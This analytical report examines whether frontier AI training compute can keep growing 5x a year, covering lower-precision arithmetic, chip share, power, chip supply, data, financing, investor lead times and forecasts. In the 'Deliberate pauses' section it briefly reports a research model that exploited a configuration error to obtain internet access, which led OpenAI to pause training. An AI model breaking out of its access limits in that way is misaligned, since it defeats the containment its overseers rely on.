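Using fewer bits per number makes arithmetic faster, but the number of bits can't be reduced indefinitely. The largest gain came with the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI, chips on average perform 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, circuits designed for matrix multiplication, about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers only doubles the speed on an H100.

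The first gain was abrupt. Nvidia's P100 from 2016 peaked at 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The V100, which introduced tensor cores, reached 125 trillion by 2018, a 6.6-fold increase. The A100 reached 312 trillion in 2020, a further 2.5-fold increase. The larger first jump probably explains why Epoch AI finds that speed per chip grew 1.6x a year in data starting in 2017, but 1.4x a year in data starting in 2018.

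New number formats spread slowly. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that each of the two main 16-bit formats took about three years to reach half of new models and became the default within five. If 8-bit training follows the same pattern, it could be standard by around 2028, with 4-bit training later. There is less evidence for the leading companies because many of them no longer disclose the format they use.

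Training with 4-bit numbers is difficult because each number can take only 16 values, and rounding errors can build up over a long run. Nvidia has still made it work in large runs. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, whose loss (its prediction error) stayed close to that of an 8-bit version. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a much larger run, Nvidia took copies of the model at three points in training and continued training them in 16-bit. Their loss differed from that of the 4-bit run by less than 0.4% on average. This suggests that the 4-bit training was stable, but it cannot show how good the model would have been after a full 16-bit run.

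The speedup is also incomplete, because some layers still need more bits. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model entirely in 4-bit, and the training became unstable after 300 billion tokens. It remained stable when they kept the last 15% of the layers in 16-bit, but the loss was still up to 1.2% higher than in a 16-bit run. They also found that short tests couldn't predict which recipe would do best, because the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens.

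If 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit and 15% of the work stays in 16-bit, a run takes 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4 = 36% of the time it would take entirely in 16-bit, a speedup of 2.8x. The speedup over a run entirely in 8-bit is only 1.4x. A company that already trains in 8-bit would therefore gain about as much from moving to 4-bit as from one more year of lengthening its runs.

These gains are in addition to the 49% yearly growth in price-performance, because Epoch AI adjusts price-performance for the number of bits but does not adjust its estimates of training compute.

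#### A larger share of the chips

Companies can also make a run larger by giving it more of the chips they already have, which seems to have contributed to past growth. If training compute grew 5x a year and training time grew 1.4x, the computing speed behind each run grew about 3.6x. Epoch AI estimates that the computing speed of the leading AI supercomputers has grown only 2.5x a year since 2019. Companies must have made up the difference by using more of each cluster for a run, using it more efficiently, or spreading runs over several clusters. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover slightly different periods and may treat number formats differently.

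A company can enlarge a training run by moving chips to it from experiments, but only until it has no chips left to move. OpenAI's final training runs took 9.6% of its spending on research compute in 2024. Because a run doesn't last all year, it occupies a larger share of the chips while it is running, so the room for growth is less than tenfold. For example, a three-month run that uses 10% of the year's research compute occupies 40% of the research chips. Giving it every chip would make it 2.5 times as large, but would stop all experiments for three months. If several runs shared that 10%, each would occupy a smaller share of the chips and have more room to grow.

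A one-off gain of this kind can temporarily hide a slowdown. If, over two years, a company doubles the share of its chips that it uses for a training run, training compute's annual growth factor will be 1.41 times that of the company's computing capacity. When the share stops rising, that extra growth disappears, even if the company keeps buying chips at the same pace.

### Removing the drivers one by one

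Epoch AI estimates that since 2020, training compute has grown 5x a year, run length 1.4x and price-performance 1.49x. If run length and price-performance stopped improving, compute would grow by roughly 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.49) = 2.4x a year, mainly from higher spending on the hardware behind a run. This is close to the 2.5x annual growth in purchase price that Cottier and colleagues found.

| What keeps growing | Growth in training compute | Time to grow 100-fold |
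|---|---|---|
| Run length, hardware spending and price-performance | 5x a year | 2.9 years |
| Hardware spending and price-performance | 3.6x a year | 3.6 years |
| Price-performance only | 1.5x a year | 11.5 years |

Growth in training compute would therefore slow moderately if training runs stopped getting longer, and much more if spending stopped growing. If both happened, compute would still rise by about half each year, because companies would replace their chips with better ones for the same money. They would probably have fewer chips, since newer chips cost more apiece.

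These rates depend on the assumed past growth rate of compute. If frontier compute has grown 4.2x a year, as in Epoch AI's preferred fit for the years after 2018, it would grow 3.0x a year if training runs stopped getting longer. That falls to 2.7x if we use the faster growth in training time since 2018, which is 1.53x a year. The last row hardly changes because it depends only on growth in price-performance, whose interval runs from 1.36x to 1.66x a year.

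The 2.4x also includes any gains from lower-precision numbers, higher utilisation and a larger share of the chips. Suppose that moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubled training compute over four years. That would account for a factor of 1.19x a year, so hardware spending would have grown only 2.0x a year. Once the move was complete and runs had stopped lengthening, training compute would grow 3.0x a year instead of 3.6x, even if spending kept growing at the same rate.

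## Can chips, power, data and money support further growth?

If developers can no longer count on longer runs and lower precision to increase training compute, they will need more chips, power, data and money. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a training run each of these inputs could support by the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, which is the size the largest runs would reach if compute grew 4x a year from its 2024 level. The study assessed technical feasibility and left open whether companies would pay for such a run.

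The last column of the table compares each ceiling with 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the central hardware estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 7x to 210x |
| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 14x to 1,400x |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 70x to 3,600x |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 40x to 140,000x |
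| Communication delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 2,100x to 71,000x |

Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips. To reach Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow 3.1x a year from Astra, or 3.5x if the lower New York Times figure for Astra is right. Growth since GPT-4 has averaged 3.0x to 3.4x a year, so the frontier could come close to Epoch AI's figure without returning to 5x a year.

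### Power

Epoch AI based its estimate of power demand on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with a peak demand of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is enough for roughly a million US homes.

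The study assumed that US data centres would have about 30 GW for AI in 2030, that the best-supplied company would get a third of it, and that this company could use 8 GW for a single training run. Companies are building faster than that. OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. That would give it as much power as the study projected for the leading company in 2030. However, this is OpenAI's own forecast, and some of its planned capacity is outside the United States, while the study counted only US capacity.

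Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites now have about 1 GW. At this pace, one would reach 6 GW around the start of 2029.

The record for computing capacity has doubled even faster, every seven months, but known plans suggest that its growth will slow. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's list, Meta's Hyperion, is planned to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about 70% of what the seven-month trend would give. Growth from Colossus 2's 1.5 million to that level would be 2.2x a year. A company could still announce a larger site, but a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so any that opens by early 2028 should already be under construction.

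These building times are surprisingly short given how long it takes to expand and connect to the power grid. Epoch AI found in 2024 that new transmission lines typically take about ten years and that new power plants wait an average of five years for a grid connection. Transformers take up to two years to arrive. Developers avoid some of these delays by using sites that already have a connection. Anthropic, for example, is getting 1.43 GW at five sites whose developers had already secured power and permits. As such sites become scarcer, grid connections could slow construction more than they do now.

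Companies can also link several sites. They then have to combine the sites' results after each batch, the set of tokens processed before the model's parameters change. Epoch AI calculated that combining results for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds over a single current network switch, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With the faster links it expected by 2030, the limit would be 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. It concluded that bandwidth would be easier to obtain than power.

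### Chips

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with roughly 6x in 2023, when sales surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that this slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any sales of it by the end of July 2026.

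Growth of 2.5x a year is in the upper part of the range that Epoch AI expected in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. Together, these assumptions imply that computing power would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year.

The study identified two production bottlenecks, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging is the step in which the manufacturer TSMC joins a processor to its memory, and TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026. High-bandwidth memory was almost sold out until 2026, and memory seems to have become the more expensive constraint. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

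Even so, chip supply is well ahead of the pace needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI calculated that such a run would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get about 20% of the world's supply, the total would need to be around 100 million. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million, roughly 13 million of them that year. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5x, the total will reach about 53 million at the end of 2026 and pass 100 million during 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, whereas in 2024 analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in the whole year.

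### Moving data between chips

A company that has enough chips and power still has to make the chips work together. In a larger cluster, each chip handles a smaller piece of every calculation, so it spends less time on arithmetic and more time exchanging results and reading from memory. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that a three-month run would stop using its chips efficiently at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Larger runs would be possible but increasingly inefficient.

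At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP there is a harder limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall. Training consists of many updates that have to happen one after another, and during each update signals must pass between chips at every layer of the network. The largest number of parameters that fits into a given training time is:

parameters ≤ (training time × batch size) ÷ (80 × number of layers × delay per signal)

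The 80 comes from four exchanges per layer and 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that 2022 research found to be most efficient. For a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the limit is about 400 trillion parameters. More chips don't raise this limit, because they can't shorten the delay. A run twice as long could have twice as many parameters and tokens, and therefore four times the compute.

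The largest training runs are approaching the first of these limits. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 14 times as much compute as Astra. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 3.4x a year, it would reach that level in late 2028. If it grows 5x a year, it would do so in spring 2028. If Meta used all of Hyperion for 90 days in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, it would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

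Epoch AI found that the limit was lower for the H100 than for the older A100, because the H100's arithmetic had improved more than its memory and network connections. Nvidia's Blackwell GB200 could have the same problem, since it performs 2.5 times as many operations a second as an H100. But GB200 systems closely connect 72 chips, compared with eight in an H100 server, which reduces the slower traffic between servers. Epoch AI's calculation covers only the A100 and H100, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

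Larger batches look more promising because chips do more work between updates. Beyond a certain size, bigger batches bring little benefit, but that size seems to grow with the amount of training data. One published formula gives it, in tokens, as 17.75 × (training tokens)^0.47. For a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on about 260 trillion tokens, this gives a batch of about 100 million tokens, 25 times the size Epoch AI gives for GPT-3. If the formula holds at this scale, training could stay efficient up to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and data movement would not be the limit this decade. The 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP limit therefore applies to the methods and hardware that Epoch AI modelled, and companies may already have unpublished methods that exceed it.

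### Training data

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, over 30 times the largest training set known at the time. If a model's size grows in proportion to its training data, 30 times more text allows about 900 times more compute, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

This limit depends heavily on how many tokens a model reads per parameter. If *D* is the number of tokens and *r* is the number of tokens per active parameter, the usual formula for training compute becomes:

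training compute ≈ 6 × D² ÷ r

At 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough for about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training. But mixture-of-experts models have fewer active parameters and can train on more text with the same compute. Nesov's guess for the largest models of 2026 implies about 130 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, the same text is enough for only 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about eight times Astra's training compute. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out around 2027 to 2029.

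Developers can stretch the supply of training text in several ways. Training on every text twice would quadruple the compute that the text can support, although a model learns less from the second pass. Images and video could add around 400 trillion tokens, since the internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and Epoch AI assumes 22 tokens per image or second of video. It is uncertain how much this material would improve a model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning uses up tasks instead of text, so the shift towards post-training also makes text less of a limit.

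Models can also generate training data for other models. Epoch AI considered a generator trained with a tenth of the new model's training compute. If the generator reasons step by step, its answers take ten times as much compute to produce but are about as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. Generating the data then takes about as much compute as training on it, which would double the total. Epoch AI says that DeepMind went further with AlphaGo Zero, using roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games as to train the network on them. That would account for most of the 240-fold difference between the two estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute.

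Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. In other areas, a model trained on generated text may learn its errors. This makes data the least certain of the limits, and it could constrain growth before chips or power do if companies fail to make good use of synthetic and visual data.

### A growing share of the world's chips

For training compute to keep growing 5x a year, the computing speed of the largest run must grow 3.6x a year, even if runs keep getting longer. The supply of new computing power grows only 2.5x a year, so the run's share of the world's chips would have to grow about 1.4x a year (3.6 ÷ 2.5), doubling every two years.

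So far, that share is small and does not seem to have risen recently. The 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips used for Astra are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 1.3% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. xAI's Colossus had 100,000 H100s until just before the release of Grok 3 in February 2025. If xAI used all of them for Grok 3, the model took about 1.5% of the computing power sold by the end of 2024. The world's stock of chips tripled during 2025, while the computing speed of the largest known run grew only about 2.5 times. A worldwide shortage of chips therefore can't fully explain why training compute has grown more slowly since Grok 3.

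Astra also appears to have used a smaller share of OpenAI's chips than GPT-4.5 did. In mid-2024, OpenAI had roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, and under Epoch AI's assumptions GPT-4.5 used between a fifth and half of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million by the end of 2025 (1.3 to 2.2 million), after roughly quadrupling its capacity in each of the previous two years. If capacity kept growing at that rate in early 2026, Astra used only about a tenth of it.

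How long the share can keep rising depends on how much of the world's computing power one run could take. The 2024 study put the ceiling at 26%, assuming that one company has a third of the world's chips and uses 80% of them for one run. A ceiling of 10% seems more realistic, because the same company would still have 70% of its chips for running experiments and serving users. The table starts from Astra's 1.3% and assumes that chip supply keeps growing 2.5x a year.

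| Highest share one run can take | Years of 5x growth if runs keep getting longer | Years of 5x growth if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 26% | 8.4 | 4.3 |

Counting from spring 2026, when OpenAI was training Astra, compute could keep growing 5x a year until about the end of 2031 if a run's share is capped at 10%. If runs stop getting longer straight away, that growth could last only until early 2029. The true date is probably in between, since runs are near their maximum useful length but may not have reached it. Catching up with the old trend would use up some of this time. If OpenAI had used enough chips to put Astra on the 5x line, the run's share would already have been about 5%.

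For one run to use 10% of the world's chips, the leading companies also have to become much larger relative to the rest of the industry. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation. The five developers with the most compute (these two, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) probably used less than half. Other companies used the rest for smaller models, recommendation systems and cloud services.

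OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the industry's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's capacity grew from 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.2 million a year later, although both figures are uncertain by about 40%. If the two companies quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, Epoch AI calculates that their share of the stock will double in 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five. If the stock grows only 2.5x a year, their share will reach that level in just over three years. After that, neither company could grow much faster than the supply of chips without taking share from the other.

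### Competition from users

Training also competes for chips with serving the customers who pay for them. The 2024 study based its figure of 80% for training on an argument about how companies should divide their compute. If they use as much compute to run last year's models as they used to train them, and training compute grows 4x a year, training takes four fifths of the total. In practice, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, and the research half included experiments as well as training. With the same split, a company with a third of the world's chips would have about 17% of the world total for all its research.

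User demand is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing 3x to 4x a year, while demand is growing about 10x, though it warns that the two are hard to compare. Chip rental prices rose around 30% in early 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, so xAI is now renting the site behind its record-setting model to a competitor.

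Every chip used for training could now be earning money by serving users instead, so large training runs cost companies more than the hardware alone. But revenue from those users also helps pay for future chips, and companies can move capacity between training and serving. Better serving methods also help. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6x.

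### Money

In 2018, Carey estimated that OpenAI's original trend could continue for at most another 3.5 to 10 years before it became unaffordable. Four years later, Lohn and Micah Musser extended the same trend line and found that, if it continued, the cost of the largest model would reach the size of US GDP.

Those who said training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months were right. If it had done so until September 2026, the largest run that month would have taken about 3.5 × 10³² FLOP. At the cost per FLOP implied by Infobae's rough estimate for Astra, $500 million to $1 billion in total, that run would cost $125 trillion to $250 trillion, or four to eight times US GDP. But cost probably didn't slow growth around 2018, since even the higher estimate for AlphaGo Zero is only $35 million, and companies have since paid far more for a single model.

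Total spending has grown greatly. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies are expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, about 3% of US GDP. The whole world spent roughly $1 trillion a year on computer hardware when OpenAI published its trend in 2018.

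The large cloud companies' investment has been rising about 70% a year, and a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year. Together, these explain why the total computing power of chips sold has grown 2.5x a year. Supply would have to grow 3.6x a year for the largest training run to keep growing 5x a year without taking a larger share of it. That would require investment to grow about 2.4x a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to nearly $6 trillion in 2029, about 17% of today's US GDP.

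Even growth of 70% a year is becoming hard to finance from profits. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter, five large cloud companies would be investing more than the cash they generate from operations. Further growth would then depend on borrowing, issuing new shares or earning more.

Lenders have been willing to finance AI compute so far, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. It traced nearly $50 billion of debt for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for TPU systems, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from the sale, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt. The largest part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75%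 interest, and the part without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The guarantees make borrowing cheaper, but they also expose suppliers to the same fall in demand that would hurt their customers.

Anthropic's stock-market filing shows revenue rising from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Over the same period, the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that one main reason was $5 billion of compute capacity secured on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones.

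A single training run is affordable at this level of revenue. Infobae's cost estimate for Astra is about 1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure is much larger, at about $10 billion in the quarter, or almost 60% of its revenue for that period. Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing 4x a year.

Anthropic's revenue is still growing fast enough to keep up, but with little margin. It rose about 150% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and a year at the third-quarter rate would multiply it by 4.6. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion under contracts that run until 2045, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. It also raises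 the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. One slower quarter is weak evidence of saturation, particularly when the company was short of chips to serve its customers.

Money therefore looks like the most serious limit on sustained growth, though not on the next one or two record training runs. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly, starting sometime between 2027 and 2029. If compute now grows 4x a year, its growth would fall to 1.4x to 1.6x a year, about the rate that better chips would provide if spending stopped rising.

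### Deliberate pauses

Companies may also limit training even when they have the chips and the money. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Anthropic also paused some training in 2026, and there have been proposals to slow development across the industry.

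OpenAI's 11-day pause was too short to affect the trend noticeably. At 3.4x a year, training compute grows about 4% in that time, far less than the usual error in estimates for individual models. New incidents could cause further pauses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

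A rule that slows every new model lowers the growth rate of training compute, but a single pause only delays later models. For example, if a company trains one new model a year, each with four times the compute of the last, adding three months of safety checks to every cycle cuts growth from 4x to 3.0x a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that growth will continue until 2030, but lists tight regulation, a change in investor sentiment, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

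## Why might growth slow gradually instead of stopping?

Training compute depends on spending, price-performance and run length, whose growth rates multiply. When one of these factors levels off, compute grows more slowly, but it stops growing only if the others also level off or if one shrinks fast enough to cancel out the rest. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x a year, so total computing speed grew about 2.5x a year. If the owners had stopped adding chips but kept replacing old ones with faster ones, total speed would still have grown 1.6x a year.

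If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a hundredfold increase takes ln 100 ÷ ln *g* years. The last column of the table shows when the largest run would reach 100 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, or about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, counting from September 2026.

| Growth rate | Where the rate comes from | Time to grow 100-fold | 100 times Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | Epoch AI's trend since 2020 | 2.9 years | mid-2029 |
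| 3.4x a year | GPT-4 to Astra, hardware estimate | 3.8 years | mid-2030 |
| 2.5x a year | current growth in chip sales | 5.0 years | autumn 2031 |
| 1.56x a year | slower growth with rising chip output | 10.4 years | early 2037 |
| 1.4x a year | better chips only | 13.7 years | spring 2040 |

If annual growth in training compute falls from 5x to 2.5x, the next hundredfold increase takes about two years longer. A further fall to 1.4x adds almost nine more years. Forecasters who agree that growth will slow can therefore disagree by a decade about when a training run of a given size will happen.

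### Investors who wait for results

Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that growth in spending on compute would slow gradually, because nobody knows how well a much larger investment would pay off. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold, and to see what each step earns before paying for the next.

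Those steps take longer as they get bigger. The lead time, from planning an investment in compute to deploying the model trained on it, depends on what a company has to build or buy:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
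| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these stages, Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. (Near the end of the article they use eight months, and say that four is plausible.)

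Longer lead times would slow growth without stopping it, even if investors never cancelled a round. As a simplified example, suppose investors triple a company's compute in each round and wait one full lead time before the next. Compute would grow 3x a year with a lead time of one year, 1.7x with two years, 1.4x with three and 1.3x with four.

Edelman and Ho applied their model to OpenAI, which they thought had over $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times push this back to around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5x a year over the decade.

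The model applies first to a company's compute stock. A company whose stock grows more slowly can still enlarge its training runs by giving them a bigger share of its chips, and Edelman and Ho thought this could sustain 5x annual growth in training compute for another one to two years. OpenAI has since lowered the share instead. Astra probably used only about a tenth of OpenAI's chips, a smaller share than GPT-4.5 used, so the company has room to raise it. If OpenAI's stock grows 3x a year and its largest run grows 5x a year, the run's share will take 2.7 years to rise from 10% to 40%.

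### What companies have built since

Colossus looks like the best counterexample. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the company built the cluster in 122 days, compared with an outside estimate of 24 months, then doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Edelman and Ho acknowledged the 122-day construction time but considered it exceptional.

Its successor, Colossus 2, allows a comparison within one company. Epoch AI first lists the site at the end of February 2025, with no computing capacity. If construction began then, xAI's building times were roughly these:

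| Site and date | H100-equivalents | Months since construction began |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 4 |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | 280,000 | 8 |
| Colossus 2, April 2026 | 560,000 | 13 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,500,000 | at most 20 |

Compared with Colossus 1, the three stages of Colossus 2 imply an extra 8 to 14 months for each tenfold increase in capacity. Even the fastest builder fits the model's rule of about a year, although this is only one company and the starting date is a guess. xAI also missed its target for Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives as one gigawatt in 12 months. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described the largest sites as approaching a gigawatt.

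Other projects have gone faster than Edelman and Ho assumed. The two cited late 2029 or 2030 as the completion date for Meta's Hyperion, but Epoch AI now expects it to be finished in January 2028. Companies also build large sites in phases and can use the early buildings long before the last one is ready.

Typical construction times cover only part of the lead time. Epoch AI's figure of about two years for a gigawatt site starts when Epoch AI sees land clearing or construction in satellite images or permits. It excludes finding a site, negotiating for power and arranging finance beforehand, and the training run afterwards, all of which Edelman and Ho include.

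The model's figures for spending have been less accurate, because spending growth has so far sped up instead of slowing as the model projected. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x, well above the model's 2.2x. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At 3x a year, spending of $15 billion in mid-2025 would reach $1 trillion in spring 2029.

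Investors also didn't always wait for returns before investing more. Much of the debt for Anthropic's expansion dates from early 2026, before its annualised revenue jumped from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in May. Epoch AI reports that the lenders release the money for chips in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year. But each payment depends on the delivery of equipment, not on proof that customers will pay to use it. The lenders had seen returns on earlier, smaller investments, since Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in 2025. They were willing to fund the next expansion before seeing returns on the last one, which shortens the wait before each investment but doesn't remove it.

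Before GPT-5 came out, Riché forecast, with only 33% confidence, that the number of chips used to train the best models would grow much more slowly right after GPT-5. Riché assumed that GPT-5 would use 250,000 chips and GPT-6 ten times as many. A data centre for GPT-6 would need 2.5 gigawatts and might take four years to build, which would limit growth in the number of chips to 1.8x a year.

The number of chips did level off, but earlier and for a different reason. Grok 3 probably used about 100,000 chips in February 2025, and Astra used only slightly more in 2026. OpenAI was not waiting for a larger building, since Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which OpenAI uses, had 370,000 H100-equivalents by October 2025, about one and a half times what Astra needed. GPT-5 was much smaller than Riché assumed, though Riché had listed this possibility as a reason for doubt. If the next run uses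 400,000 chips, as Nvidia's chief executive expects, the number will have started growing again.

### If spending stops growing

Edelman and Ho describe spending that grows ever more slowly. Nesov considered what happens if it stops growing altogether. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov compared the clusters used for the largest pre-training runs every two years and extended the trend to 2028:

| Year | Cluster | Speed in 16-bit arithmetic (FLOP/s) | Cost |
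|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

The speed of these clusters grows about 3.55x a year and their cost about 2.35x. If that trend continued, a cluster would cost $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, spending would level off around 2028 and only price-performance would keep improving, at about 1.4x a year.

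From 2022 to 2028, the speed of the largest cluster would have grown about 2,000-fold. At 1.4x a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22.6 years (ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4), until about 2050. Nesov describes this growth as 3.7 times slower, referring to the slope on a logarithmic chart.

Nesov's 2026 post on model sizes forecasts a smaller training run in 2028 than the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP projected here. But it then has compute growing 2.2x a year for three years, which is a much gentler slowdown than an immediate fall to 1.4x.

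One commenter thought 1.4x too low and did the calculation from the supply of chips instead of from money:

compute of a run ∝ chip speed per area × area of chips produced × share used in the run × time

For the three years after the post, the commenter expected chip speed per unit of area to grow 1.35x a year, production 1.65x and the share used in one run 1.5x. Together these give about 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's 3.55x. In this forecast, after investment slows, the share stops rising, production grows 1.3x a year and chip speed 1.2x, which gives 1.56x a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

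The commenter thought part of the gap between 1.56x and 1.4x came from Nvidia's profit margins, which should shrink once buyers stop increasing their spending. Nesov replied that margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a cluster. Without them, the same money would buy 2.5 times as much compute, which saves slightly under three years out of 22. Lower prices are also a one-off gain. If they come before 2029, they add to the fast period and make the later slowdown look sharper.

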